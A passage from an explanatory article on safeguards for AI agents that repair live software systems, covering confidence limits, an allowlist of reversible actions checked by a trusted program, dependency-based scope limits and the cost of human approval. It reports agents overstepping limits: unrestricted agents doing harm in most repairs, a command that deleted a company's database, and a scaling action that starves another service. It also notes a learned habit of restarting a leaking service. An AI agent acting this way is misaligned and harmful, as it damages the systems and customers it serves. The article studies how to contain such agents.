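The software's rate of false remediations exceeded the 10% limit the researchers had set. With a 5% limit, the rate was 7.8%, and it stayed below the limit only at the loosest setting they report, 20%, where it was 16.2%. They acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee, because nobody can verify that past records cover every situation a live system will meet. Wrong diagnoses increased false remediations, which rose to 15.1% when a random cause replaced the true one in 30% of incidents.

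A repair counted as successful if the metrics recovered within 60 seconds, so the labels the software learned from could not reflect harm that took longer to appear. For instance, the software could learn to keep restarting a leaking service.

### Only actions with a known way back

A third design doesn't use predictions of harm to decide whether an action may run. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026), the agent can only fill in a plan, not type commands. The plan is made up of seven types of action: restarting a service, draining it, restoring its traffic, cutting off a faulty dependency, limiting requests, changing the number of copies, and restoring an earlier configuration. A small trusted program checks the plan and carries it out.

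Each type of action has a recovery method defined in advance in case the plan fails. A restart can run again. Adding three copies can be reversed exactly by removing three. Draining a service needs a compensating step that restores its traffic. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database table, are not on the list, and the trusted program blocks them unless a person authorises them separately. Without that authorisation, the command that deleted PocketOS's database would not have run.

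The trusted program also limits where the agent may act. It uses records of requests between services to work out which services depend on each other, and rejects actions outside the affected group. On a test application with a known structure, every link it found was real, and it missed 6% of the actual links. But where a company records only half of its requests, only 46% of the links are visible, so the program may draw the group too small.

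Bindschaedler counts a repair as harmful if it makes delays or errors more than 10% worse for more than 30 seconds, ignoring the first five seconds. The agents used GPT-4, a model from 2023.

| Agent | Harmful repairs in simulation (100 incidents each) | Harmful repairs on a live test system |
|---|---|---|
| Free to use any command | 77% | 90% of 30 |
| Limited to the seven types | 24% | 0 of 30 |
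| Limited, with a second agent reviewing each plan | 4% | 0 of 50 |

The results point clearly in one direction, but with zero harm in 30 repairs, the paper's interval still allows a true harm rate of up to 12%. The test system had ten services and light traffic, and the simulation assumed the worst about how damage spreads. The 90% figure comes from an old model with unrestricted access, and a current model might do much less harm even without limits.

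A reversible action can still do damage before anyone reverses it, as Bindschaedler points out. Changing the number of copies is one of the permitted types of action. If the agent responds to checkout's timeouts by increasing the copies from 10 to 20, each with a limit of 10 connections, checkout can take all 200 database connections and cut off invoicing, as before. Removing the extra copies later frees the connections, but the missing invoices will still be late. The list of permitted actions would, however, have stopped the agent from emptying the queue of paid orders.

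### Slower repairs and more work for people

The delays are short when no person is involved. GuardedAct's simulation takes about eight seconds per action, and Bindschaedler's agents need about 13 seconds to diagnose, plan and review. For services that receive requests from outside, the agents' delay makes little difference: recovery took 73.4 seconds with the agents and 75.1 when Kubernetes restarted the service. Other services recovered in 23 seconds with the agents and in 10 with an automatic restart. For those, it would make sense to restart the service automatically first and call the agents only if that fails.

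Human review is the larger burden. At GuardedAct's rate, a team whose agent proposes 100 actions a week would have to review 35 of them. At ten minutes each, that would take almost six hours, some of them at night. Reviews also keep customers waiting. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to approve a harmless restart, the shop loses 15 minutes of orders. Neither GuardedAct's results nor those of Dai and colleagues show how many of the repairs sent to people would have done harm, so the harm prevented per review can't be calculated.

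Dai and colleagues try to save engineers' time by calling them less often when they are busy. The software sends 27.8% of decisions to people at a load of 0.5 on the paper's scale, but only 2.8% at 0.8. This avoids sending engineers more requests than they have time to read. But it also means the software acts alone most often during large outages, when engineers are busiest and a wrong repair can do the most damage.

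Requiring a person to approve every action does not guarantee careful decisions either. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that recommends how to contain intruders in a company's network, for instance by isolating a computer, and changes nothing until a person approves. The median time from detection to approval was 6.3 seconds. In a few seconds, a person can reject an obviously absurd action but can hardly find out whether the computer to be isolated runs the payroll.

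The short list of permitted actions reduced damage in both studies that tested it separately, and it interrupted nobody. But it can also block useful repairs. An agent limited to Bindschaedler's seven action types could not have raised checkout's connection limit. That repair was wrong because the database was full, but it would have been right if the database had spare capacity. Owners can add action types if they define how to reverse each one and which parts of the system it affects. They can easily define how to reverse a change to a connection limit, but it is harder to know that the change affects invoicing.
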